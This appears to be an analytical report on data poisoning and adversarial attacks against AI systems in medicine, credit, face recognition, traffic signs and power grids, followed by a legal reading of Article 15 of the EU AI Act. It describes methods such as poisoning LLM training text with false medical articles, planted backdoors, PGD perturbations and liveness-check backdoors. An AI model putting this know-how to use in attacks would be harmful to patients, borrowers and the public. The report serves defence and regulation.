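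The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, counted English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a source of AI training data. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl adds about 2 billion pages in each monthly release, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. That is about the lowest share of poisoned data that Graf and colleagues tested, but their poison repeated a single preference, while the Pravda articles cover many subjects.

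The lab could not test whether Pravda articles had changed a model, because the largest suitable one, Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained on data collected up to December 2023, before most of the articles existed. When the researchers gave it the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Many pages from a pro-Chinese network, Glassbridge, were archived without their text because the sites loaded it in a way the crawler could not read. A page's presence in a public archive therefore does not reliably show that a model has learned its content.

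Some people want to damage AI models in general. A project called Poison Fountain began in January 2026 and offers website owners links to faulty computer code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore noted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) that nobody knew at launch how many sites would take part or whether developers could filter the code out. The Reddit forum r/poison started the same month and had 46,000 followers by August. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary draws on search results, so this probably also involved retrieved text rather than a poisoned model.

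Unwanted text also gets into training data without any attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, estimated from the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o that about 0.5% of the web pages in its training data related to a single Chinese adult-content phrase. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply up to 17.8% of the web text available in some less common languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. Spam and state news can both distort a model, but they also have human readers, and their presence does not prove that anyone intended to poison training data.

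### Whether attacks are increasing

Efforts to plant material on the public web have grown since 2024, as the Pravda figures and the new activist groups show. But no reliable count shows growth in successful poisoning, and the campaigns described above affected chatbots and search summaries, not credit, medical or biometric systems. Writers on security often go further than this evidence and treat the increase in attacks as a fact. For example, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) lists the rise of data poisoning attacks among the obstacles to adopting machine learning.

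Research on these attacks has expanded, but the number of papers reflects what researchers study, not how often attacks happen. A demonstration shows only that an attack can work under the test conditions. One full-scale model is known to contain deliberate poison, which its own developers added. *Apertus* (2025), the report on this open language model, explains that they included 50 harmless test conversations, twice each, to study whether the effects last.

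The US government's 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks but does not count them. ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, had 84 entries in February 2026, according to the digest Last Week in AI. That number grows when MITRE describes a new method or divides an old one, whether or not criminals use it. ATLAS also has case studies, but these include exercises by researchers as well as real incidents, so their total is not a count of attacks either.

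ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the main European count of incidents. Its latest threat landscape covers 8,257 incidents in 2025, drawn mostly from open sources (Pogorelec, 2026, *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*). Attempts to knock websites offline made up 51.3% of these, and unauthorised access 39.5%. Data poisoning is not a headline category, so an attack that altered training records would probably be counted under unauthorised access.

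ENISA's incident totals cannot show whether attacks are increasing. Its 2025 report analysed 4,875 incidents, down from 11,079 in the previous edition, but *European Cyber Threat Landscape 2026* (Hamlaoui, 2026) attributes the fall to a change of method. According to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across Europe*, the 2025 report described attacks on the AI supply chain as rising, but these can include malware in software packages as well as poisoned data.

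Public incident databases, such as the one Apruzzese and colleagues searched for gradient attacks, depend on someone noticing the harm, finding its cause and publishing the findings. A company that discovers poisoned records has little reason to announce it, so these databases probably miss cases.

Automated collection can also inflate the numbers. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to label news reports as incidents or hazards. One entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), is based on a security company's survey rather than a particular event. The stated reason for including it is that 59.2% of respondents had experienced AI-driven social engineering, which means tricking people rather than models.

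### Surveys of firms

IO, which sells a security compliance platform, surveyed 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US in 2025, and 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. That would be about 780 organisations, which is hard to reconcile with the small number of publicly described cases.

The respondents may have been wrong about whether their companies had been poisoned. Poisoning is hard to detect, even for specialists looking for it, so a respondent whose company had missed an attack would have answered no. CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) reports that experts use the term differently depending on where the manipulation happens, so a manager might also have counted a corrupted document store, or bad data with an innocent cause, as poisoning. The survey may therefore overstate or understate the number of companies affected, and its results don't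 show which.

Survey results can differ widely even for deepfakes, which are easier to recognise than poisoned data. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* says that 20% of organisations in IO's survey reported deepfake incidents, down from 33% a year earlier. Gartner (2025), a research company, surveyed 302 security leaders the same year and reported 62%, about three times IO's figure. The companies surveyed and the wording of the questions differed, and comparing poisoning figures from different surveys would have the same problem.

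Gartner also found that 29% of organisations had experienced an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications, and 32% an attack through prompts. Neither figure measures poisoned training data. Other surveys cover attackers who use AI. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports that 35% of European organisations polled could not say whether an AI-powered attack had hit them.

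### Why attacks might increase

The best-supported reason to expect more poisoning is that developers rely on outside data and models. Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents in several open training datasets, and a company that downloads a finished model inherits whatever its makers failed to filter out. Among high-risk systems, this risk is greatest when the provider fine-tunes someone else's model, whereas a lender that trains a small model on its own records gives outsiders no new way to poison it.

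Poisoning is also cheap, but it was already cheap in 2022, when Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks and found none. Attackers evidently need more than a low cost. They also need a reason to attack and a way to check that the poison has worked, and checking may take months if the developer has not yet trained its next model. Propagandists and activists can accept that uncertainty more easily than criminals who want a quick return.

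Public tools reduce the skill needed to poison data. Poison Fountain supplies ready-made poisoned data, and researchers publish the code for many of their attacks. Open datasets such as Dolma 3 come with their filtering software, so an attacker can check beforehand whether a poisoned page would pass the filters. Defenders can examine the open data too, and there is no good evidence yet on whether attackers or defenders gain more from this openness.

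AI makes it easier to write poisoned text in bulk, and the Pravda network already uses AI tools to produce its articles. ENISA observed criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists using AI in 2025, and in November 2026 Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported the agency's warning about the scale of AI-assisted attacks. These findings concern attackers' use of AI as a tool. The security company Sophos (2026) believes AI mostly speeds up familiar operations and sees limited evidence of entirely new types of attack.

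Targets are also becoming more valuable. An agent with access to passwords or payments could be worth a long and uncertain effort to poison. But as with gradient attacks, criminals usually have easier options. Someone who has broken into a lender's systems can steal its customers' data immediately instead of altering loan records and waiting for the lender to train its next model on them.

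## Effects in medicine, credit, biometrics and infrastructure

Evidence about the harm poisoning and gradient attacks could do to high-risk systems comes from experiments. Researchers built most of the attacked models themselves, but a few experiments tested products already in use.

### False medical text in training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attacker who publishes false medical articles for developers to collect as training text. They altered copies of The Pile, a public text collection. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appeared in about 4.5% of the collection's documents. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the genuine material on one of the three fields with false articles written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered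 copies made more false statements about the poisoned topics and more harmful statements about medical subjects the researchers had not poisoned.

The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned data. At the lowest level, false claims about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained wrong information at this level, but that figure means little without the error rate of a clean model.

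The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Such benchmarks are mostly exam questions on many subjects, so errors on one topic probably changed the overall score very little. Multiple-choice tests also cannot detect false advice that appears only in longer answers.

Further training on instructions did not repair the models, but checking their answers worked better. Alber and colleagues wrote software that compares medical statements with a database of verified relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%. The two figures imply that about one alarm in five was false.

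Alber and colleagues estimate that the same attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They assume that the number of articles must grow with the amount of training text. Souly and colleagues found that this is not true of backdoors, but a backdoor's trigger does not appear in genuine text, whereas false claims about vaccines compete with true ones in the training text. For false facts, the percentage of training text that is poisoned may therefore be a better measure than the number of articles.

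The researchers edited the dataset directly. A real attacker could instead put false pages online just before a web crawl and hide the text in the pages' code, according to NYU Langone, where the team's leader works. One example was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for medical assistants that retrieve documents, instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

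### Altered medical images

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports white-box attacks on three types of neural network that detect disease in chest X-rays. One test covered atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the other covered 15 conditions. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

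| Test | Network | Unaltered | PGD | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 15 conditions | DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 15 conditions | ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 conditions | EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The diffusion attack uses an image generator that rebuilds the X-ray under the guidance of a short text prompt. The attacker follows the classifier's gradient back through the generator and adjusts the prompt's encoding until the classifier misdiagnoses the rebuilt X-ray. The attack has no fixed ε. Among the images that fooled the classifier, the researchers kept the one closest to the original.

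PGD hardly affected two of the networks in the atelectasis test. White-box PGD usually does far more damage to an undefended network, so the paper may have used a weak version, which would exaggerate the advantage of its own attack.

A clinician's reading of the X-ray stayed the same after the diffusion attack for 95.9% of images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in the 15-condition test. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease, so the classifier's changed answer was not clearly wrong. Pal and colleagues say several radiologists should repeat the assessment.

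In other experiments, very small changes had large effects. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites results with ε = 0.004, about one grey level in 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that PGD cut the accuracy of models that answer questions about medical images to about 25%.

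Federated learning may give an attacker white-box access, because every participating hospital holds a copy of the model. *Secure yet fragile* assumes the attacker has compromised one hospital's machine and can compute gradients on it.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without access to their internals. They used PGD on four other, public models to alter 1,000 medical images, then submitted those images to the six. The attack changed pixels by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, and only in background areas away from the part that matters for diagnosis. In one example, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as normal.

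An AI judge scored each attack higher the more it changed the diagnosis while keeping the answer plausible. The average score was 0.79 out of 1 for InternVL, an open model, and just under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these scores are not misdiagnosis rates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were general-purpose commercial products, not approved medical devices, and their makers have since released newer models.

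### Loan applications that obey the rules

Simonetto and colleagues tested their constrained attacks on five neural networks designed for tabular data, using Lending Club loans. They attacked only applications that the model should refuse. The table compares an earlier gradient attack, which ignores the links between fields, with their full attack, which respects them and combines gradients with a search.

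| Network | Accuracy before attack | After attack ignoring links | After constrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.2% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |

The earlier attack looks harmless partly because an application whose fields contradict each other is scored as a failed attack, on the assumption that the lender's software would reject it. A tester who relied on this attack would wrongly conclude that all five networks were safe, but counting impossible applications as successes could make a safe network look vulnerable.

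*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the comparison to more than 200 models and five datasets. Among models with ordinary training, neither accuracy without an attack nor resistance to unconstrained attacks predicted resistance to constrained ones. In the table above, the gap between the most and least accurate of the five networks is about three percentage points before the attack and more than 50 after it.

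The same method also worked on records of intensive care patients. The researchers attacked cases in which the patient had died, trying to make the models predict survival. One network's accuracy on these cases fell from 79.7% to 5.3%, and another's from 77.5% to 60.9%.

These are laboratory results, obtained under conditions that favoured the attacker. If every field runs from 0 to 1, the L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of half the full range in a single field, five times what Niewzwaag and colleagues permitted. The attacker also knew which fields the model used. Simonetto and colleagues point out that real lenders calculate some fields internally, where applicants can't see them, and that staff who check applications by hand may catch odd values. An applicant who has to guess the hidden fields would probably do worse than the attacker in the table.

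### Face recognition and liveness checks

A face recognition system turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x) and compares it with the list f(v) stored for a known person v. It reports a match if the two are similar enough. An impostor who can alter the image therefore tries to solve

maximise similarity(f(x + δ), f(v)) over all permitted δ

Someone who wants to avoid recognition minimises the same quantity. Many systems also run a liveness check to determine whether the camera is facing a real person or a picture of one.

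To alter pixels, an attacker must gain access to the image after the camera has taken it or use a service that accepts uploaded photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) covers ways to make altered faces transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect.

Injected video also bypasses the camera. The attacker runs software that the computer treats as a webcam and uses it to supply a recorded or generated face. The video needs no adversarial perturbation, and a liveness check that looks for the edge of a photograph or the glare of a screen will find neither.

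In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something in front of the camera. The 2026 survey *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* lists printed photographs, replayed video, masks, glasses with adversarial patterns, and patterns projected onto the face. Only the glasses and projections depend on a weakness in the model's mathematics. A good mask works because it looks like the victim. *Virtual U*, a 2016 study that the survey cites, defeated liveness checks with virtual models built from people's public photographs.

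Two experiments from 2026 show how varied physical attacks have become. *Ghost Attack* (2026) tests a 19th-century illusion against five face recognition models. The other experiment uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the camera's signal instead of changing what is in front of the camera. The camera was pointed at images from a public face dataset, not at live people, so that other laboratories could repeat the test under the same conditions.

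An attacker can also poison the data used to train the liveness check. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), the attacker takes features from a spoofed face, such as a photograph of the victim, and hides them in a picture of a live face. The picture looks unchanged and is correctly labelled "live", so this is a clean-label attack, like feature collision. A model trained on it learns to associate those features with live faces, so the spoof later passes the check.

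An impostor has to pass both the liveness check and the face comparison. If a mask passes the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 50%, it passes both in 10%, assuming the two results are independent. A high success rate against a face recognition model alone is therefore weak evidence of how often the attack would work against a complete system such as a passport gate.

### Traffic signs

Traffic-sign recognition provides the best evidence from deployed products, although the EU regulates car safety mainly through vehicle laws rather than Article 15. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They put printed patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs to keep the cars from recognising the signs. They made the patches with three published attacks and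 two public AI models, without access to the cars' software.

Of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 failed every time. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One attack with a reported success rate of 89.8% failed against every car.

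Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign that they had seen for one second, even after the researchers had hidden it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, while a fake sign has to work only once. If there are n such moments and an attack works at each with an independent probability p, then

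probability of hiding a sign = pⁿ

probability of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign on each drive, a patch that hides the sign 90% of the time will hide it at all ten on about 35% of drives. A fake sign that the car detects 10% of the time will be detected at least once on about 65% of drives.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it.

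Fake signs have worked better in practice. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate in making commercial cars display a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning. Both studies measured what appeared on the car's display, not whether the car braked. A copy of a real sign would presumably have the same effect, so the adversarial version is a new danger only if people are less likely to notice it than a copy.

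### Power grids and computer networks

Electricity companies forecast demand, or load, to decide how much power to generate. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes how poisoning a forecasting model with inflated records makes it predict too much demand, which wastes money, while poisoning it with lowered records can lead to blackouts. If an attacker raises 30% of past values by 20%, average recorded demand goes up by 6%.

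Attackers can also use gradients to choose how to change the data. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) describes an attack on models that set the output of power stations. The attack changes the load data within limits chosen to avoid detection and pushes the models towards setting output higher than necessary. The review *Data Poisoning* (2024) cites work in which false load or temperature records worsened forecasts despite detectors.

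Evasion may be easier, because forecasts depend on weather data from outside the company. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) assumes an attacker who can only query the forecasting model and change public inputs such as weather data. The false forecast then disrupts the plan for restoring power after an outage. *Hybrid VAE-Transformer-based multi-task learning for cyberattack detection and fault classification* found that, at electric vehicle charging stations, altering sensor readings with PGD was the hardest attack to distinguish from normal operation. These experiments used simulations or recorded data, not working grids.

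Simonetto and colleagues' tests on network traffic show how much an intrusion detector's apparent safety depends on how long the tester runs the attack. The search they added to their gradient attack cut one model's accuracy in detecting traffic from hijacked computers from 96.1% to zero, while another model still scored 94.0%. The second model's accuracy also fell to zero when the search ran for 1,000 rounds. Two of the five models did not weaken at all.

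### Who could attack and how soon anyone would notice

The sectors differ in who has the opportunity and motive to attack, as the table sets out.

| Sector | Who could alter the data | Who might gain | Who is harmed | When someone might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Web publishers, hospital staff, intruders | Insurance fraudsters, propagandists | Patients | At once if a doctor also reads the scan; possibly years for poisoned data |
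| Credit | Applicants, data suppliers, lender's staff | Borrowers who would otherwise be refused | Lenders, people wrongly refused | Months or years, when loans default |
| Biometrics | Anyone facing the camera, suppliers of face images | Impostors, people avoiding identification | Account holders, the public | When a victim reports a theft, or never |
| Infrastructure | Passers-by, suppliers of weather or meter data, intruders | Saboteurs, extortionists, hostile states | Drivers, electricity customers | Seconds for a road sign; hours or days for a forecast |

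Attacks on credit and biometric systems reward an individual attacker most directly, with a loan or access to an account. In medicine, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly rates a fraudulent insurance claim as low-risk. In infrastructure, few people profit from a false load forecast, but it could harm a whole region.

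Errors caused by poisoning are easier to detect when the correct answer is known soon. An electricity company can compare yesterday's forecast with actual demand, so it can quickly notice a large error, even if it doesn't know the cause. Medical errors can stay hidden much longer. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a million, so that a hospital network's AI misses early lung cancers in some groups of patients. The errors look like existing health inequalities, and investigators find the cause only years later. This delay is plausible because a missed cancer may take years to show.

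A lender learns that it approved the wrong person when the loan defaults, but it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. If an attacker poisoned a credit model's training data so that the model refused a particular group, those refusals would leave no defaults for the lender to investigate.

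## What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(5) contains the duty to resist poisoning and adversarial examples. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets no perturbation budget, maximum attack success rate or tolerable share of poisoned records, so each provider has to judge how much protection its system needs.

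For an AI system that reads X-rays, the provider is normally the company that makes it, and the deployer is the hospital that uses it. The Act's recitals explain the reasons for its rules but are not themselves binding.

### Attacks and accidental faults

Article 15(4) covers accidental faults and Article 15(5) covers attacks. Their wording differs in several ways.

| | Accidental faults, Article 15(4) | Attacks, Article 15(5) |
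|---|---|---|
| Standard | "as resilient as possible" | "resilient" |
| Measures | Technical and organisational | Technical solutions |
| Examples in the text | Backup plans, control of feedback loops | Measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks |

A provider often cannot tell at first whether a problem is a fault or an attack. If a lender finds 200 charged-off loans labelled "fully paid", a clerk may have made a mistake or taken a bribe. The mistake would fall under Article 15(4) and the bribe under Article 15(5), but checking the labels against payment records would reveal the false ones in both cases.

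The two duties also overlap when a system learns from the results of its own decisions. Article 15(4) requires providers to control such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Nolte and colleagues point out that even a fixed model can change the data around it, and that Article 15(1) may require its provider to deal with the effects. An attacker can exploit a feedback loop, for example by submitting a false loan application that may later become training data.

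The Act's terms can confuse engineers because it treats resistance to attacks as cybersecurity, while machine-learning papers call it "adversarial robustness". Nolte and colleagues trace the split to the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. The EU's earlier ethics guidelines had placed resistance to attacks under technical robustness, and Recital 27 of the Act still places it there.

### The listed attacks

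Article 15(5) lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Confidentiality attacks try to extract information about the training data or the model. Nolte and colleagues read the list as open, so an unlisted attack can still fall under the general duty to be resilient. The table shows how the wording applies to particular attacks.

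| Attack | Where it fits in Article 15(5) |
|---|---|
| Flipped labels in loan records | Data poisoning |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model that the provider fine-tunes | Model poisoning |
| X-ray altered with PGD | Adversarial examples |
| CV containing a backdoor's trigger | Adversarial examples, combined with data or model poisoning |
| False note in an AI assistant's document store | Adversarial examples, because the note becomes part of the model's input |
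| Malicious update from one hospital in federated learning | General duty, or data poisoning if the attacker changed the hospital's records |
| Edited neurons in a finished model file | General duty |

It is debatable whether editing a trained model's neurons counts as model poisoning under the Act. Nolte and colleagues describe model poisoning as manipulation of a trained model, which would include such edits, but the Act's definition covers only "pre-trained components used in training".

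The Act requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, but does not define these verbs. A lender could prevent poisoning by restricting who can edit loan records, and detect it by comparing the records' labels with borrowers' payments. It could respond by switching to manual decisions, then resolve the problem by removing the false records and retraining the model. "Control for" is less clear, but may mean limiting harm from undetected attacks, for instance by having staff check a sample of approvals. Making a model withstand PGD therefore meets only part of this requirement.

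Article 15 requires these measures only "where appropriate". A lender that trains a logistic regression from scratch uses no pre-trained components, so it does not need defences against model poisoning. The phrase does not expressly excuse a provider that leaves out a useful measure because of its cost.

"Model flaws" has no settled meaning in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a coding mistake, but poisoning and adversarial examples can work on a model without one. Nolte and colleagues propose that the term means flaws that let an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading fits the subject of Article 15(5) but adds little to the general duty in that paragraph.

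The Act does not define "AI-specific vulnerability". Nolte and colleagues suggest that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when hand-written rules replaced the AI model. Data poisoning meets this test because hand-written rules have no training data. Overstating an income does not meet it, because the same lie would work against a rule that approves everyone earning over €40,000. But Article 15(5) also lists inputs designed to make the AI model make a mistake, and an applicant who tries different incomes until the model approves one has designed such an input. The test is therefore too narrow to determine which attacks a provider must consider.

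### Applicants, insiders and suppliers

Article 15(5) concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", another phrase it does not define. The recital on cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 76 Cybersecurity appropriate to the risks*) refers instead to "malicious third parties". A researcher who breaks into a system to expose a weakness may be unauthorised without being malicious. Only the article is binding, so the attacker's motive should not matter.

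A loan applicant is allowed to submit a form but not to falsify it. An applicant who sends dozens of trial applications to find the approval threshold fits the wording of Article 15(5) fairly well. Someone who rounds up their income is harder to describe as "exploiting system vulnerabilities", unless the lender's failure to verify incomes counts as a vulnerability. The provider should consider such exaggeration anyway, because Article 15(4) covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people.

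It is unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15(5) includes an employee who changes labels in the provider's own database. "Third parties" could exclude staff, or "unauthorised" could cover anyone who exceeds their permissions. The paragraph's data poisoning provision supports the broader reading, because it covers attacks on the training data without specifying the attacker.

The main protections against insiders are often organisational, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to labels. Nolte and colleagues note that Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, although other EU cybersecurity rules also require organisational measures. They consider it unclear whether providers must take organisational measures too. They add that deployers must do so, which eases the problem. However, precautions at a hospital that uses a model cannot stop someone from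 poisoning data at the company that trains it.

Two other texts suggest that a provider's plan should include organisational measures. Under Recital 76, providers should take "suitable measures, such as security controls", which are not limited to technical ones. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends combining established security practices and procedures with AI-specific controls. The report analysed the Commission's proposal, not the final Act.

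A company that supplies a model is a third party, and permission to download its model does not authorise the company to plant a backdoor in the resulting system. The provider of the high-risk system still has to meet Article 15 even if an intruder planted the backdoor without the supplier's knowledge.

Under the amended Article 25(4), a provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A recruitment firm could use this agreement to obtain details of a model's training data or access for testing. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds face recognition on a small open-source model may therefore have to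 check that model without the supplier's help.

Article 15(5) concerns attempts to alter an AI system. Someone who buys an expired domain to poison a dataset has no permission to alter the system that learns from the images on that website, even though they have the right to change those images.

### How much resilience is enough

Article 15 requires security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues note that the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An applicant who inflates their income to deceive a credit model mainly causes the lender a financial loss, which is not one of these risks. Poisoned training records that make the model reject applicants from an ethnic group would affect fundamental rights. On this reading, Article 15 requires stronger protection against poisoned records than against inflated incomes,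 even if the lender worries more about bad loans.

Nolte and colleagues offer two readings of "relevant circumstances". The narrow reading covers only circumstances that are important for a particular purpose. The broad reading covers everything known or foreseeable that could affect cybersecurity, as in the Act's rule on instructions for use. Published research makes more attacks foreseeable. Nasr and colleagues attacked Gmail using a public copy of its file-type model, so a provider that publishes its own model could hardly call white-box attacks unforeseeable.

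Providers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act does not require complete protection, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to defences.

They also argue that the Act sets a slightly lower standard for cybersecurity than for robustness, because Article 15(4), on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires them only to be "resilient". In their view, this makes sense because providers have more control over accidental faults than over attackers.

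The text only partly supports this argument. "As resilient as possible" can also be read as a concession that full resilience may be impossible, and Article 15(1) requires the same "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity. The explanation is also weaker for poisoning than for evasion, because a provider chooses its data suppliers and decides who can edit its training records, whereas it cannot control what a stranger puts in front of a camera. A provider would take a legal risk by doing less to stop deliberate mislabelling than accidental mislabelling.

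The limits of current security technology may not excuse a provider from complying with Article 15. The European Commission's research centre accepted that methods for securing AI models are limited, and suggested that other protections could make up for this. For example, a lender could cap how many applications each person can submit. But the centre also concluded that some systems built on emerging AI technology may be unable to comply. If so, the best protection currently available is not always "appropriate", and a provider may have to keep a system off the market.

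### The whole system and its parts

Most experiments on poisoning and evasion test a model, but Article 15 applies to AI systems, which also include databases, sensors, user interfaces and software that processes inputs and outputs. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. The European Commission's research centre concluded that the requirement in Article 15 applies to the whole system and not directly to its internal components.

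The centre's reading fits the text better, since Article 15(5) requires "systems" to be resilient and does not set a minimum standard for each part. A vulnerable model could therefore be acceptable inside a well-protected system. The provider still has to examine the parts to learn how an attack could succeed, so the two approaches may involve much of the same work. But results from testing each part separately can be hard to combine. For example, multiplying the failure rates of a face comparison and a liveness check understates the risk if the same masks fool both.

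The Act does not explain how to measure "consistent" performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest using the variance of a measure over time, which is the average squared distance from its mean. Suppose two systems have the following robust accuracy in four quarterly tests:

system A: 60%, 58%, 61%, 59%; mean 59.5%, variance 1.25

system B: 75%, 45%, 70%, 48%; mean 59.5%, variance 173.25

System A is more consistent, though some variation is unavoidable and the Act sets no limit on it. Variance cannot show whether a system is good enough, because a model that always fails has zero variance. Measured robustness may also fall because the test has improved. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 defended models that had not changed. A provider would need to repeat an old test to check for changes in the system, and run new ones to keep up with attackers.

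The choice of accuracy measure can also hide an attack. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants will default. A model refuses 70 of them and approves 810 of the other 900, so its accuracy is 88%. If an attack gets all 100 defaulters approved, accuracy falls only to 81%, but the share of defaulters refused falls from 70% to zero. Article 15(3) leaves the choice of measure to the provider. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some measures than others and call for research into "robustness hacking".

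### Risk management before release

The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes a process for managing risks throughout a system's lifecycle. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, takes measures to address them, and updates its assessment with data from actual use. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain. The residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be acceptable. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development or design, or by providing technical information.

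The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose the provider of an AI system that reads medical scans estimates a 1% chance each year that poisoned data gets past its checks and causes 50 missed cancers before anyone notices. The expected harm is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 missed cancers a year. If the provider compared the system's output with biopsy results every month and could find the problem after ten missed cancers, the expected harm would fall to 0.1. The provider could test how quickly these comparisons catch a planted error, but it has little basis for the 1% estimate because there is no reliable count of real poisoning attacks. The Act does not prescribe this calculation or set an acceptable level of risk.

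Providers must test the system before release against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. For example, a lender could require that PGD attacks with ε = 0.1 succeed in fewer than 5% of attempts. Setting the threshold first prevents the lender from adjusting it to fit the test results, though the lender could still choose a lenient one.

A defence can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Article 9 calls for an appropriate balance between the Act's requirements, and Nolte and colleagues note that the technical documentation must explain any trade-offs. They do not expect standards to prescribe an exact balance.

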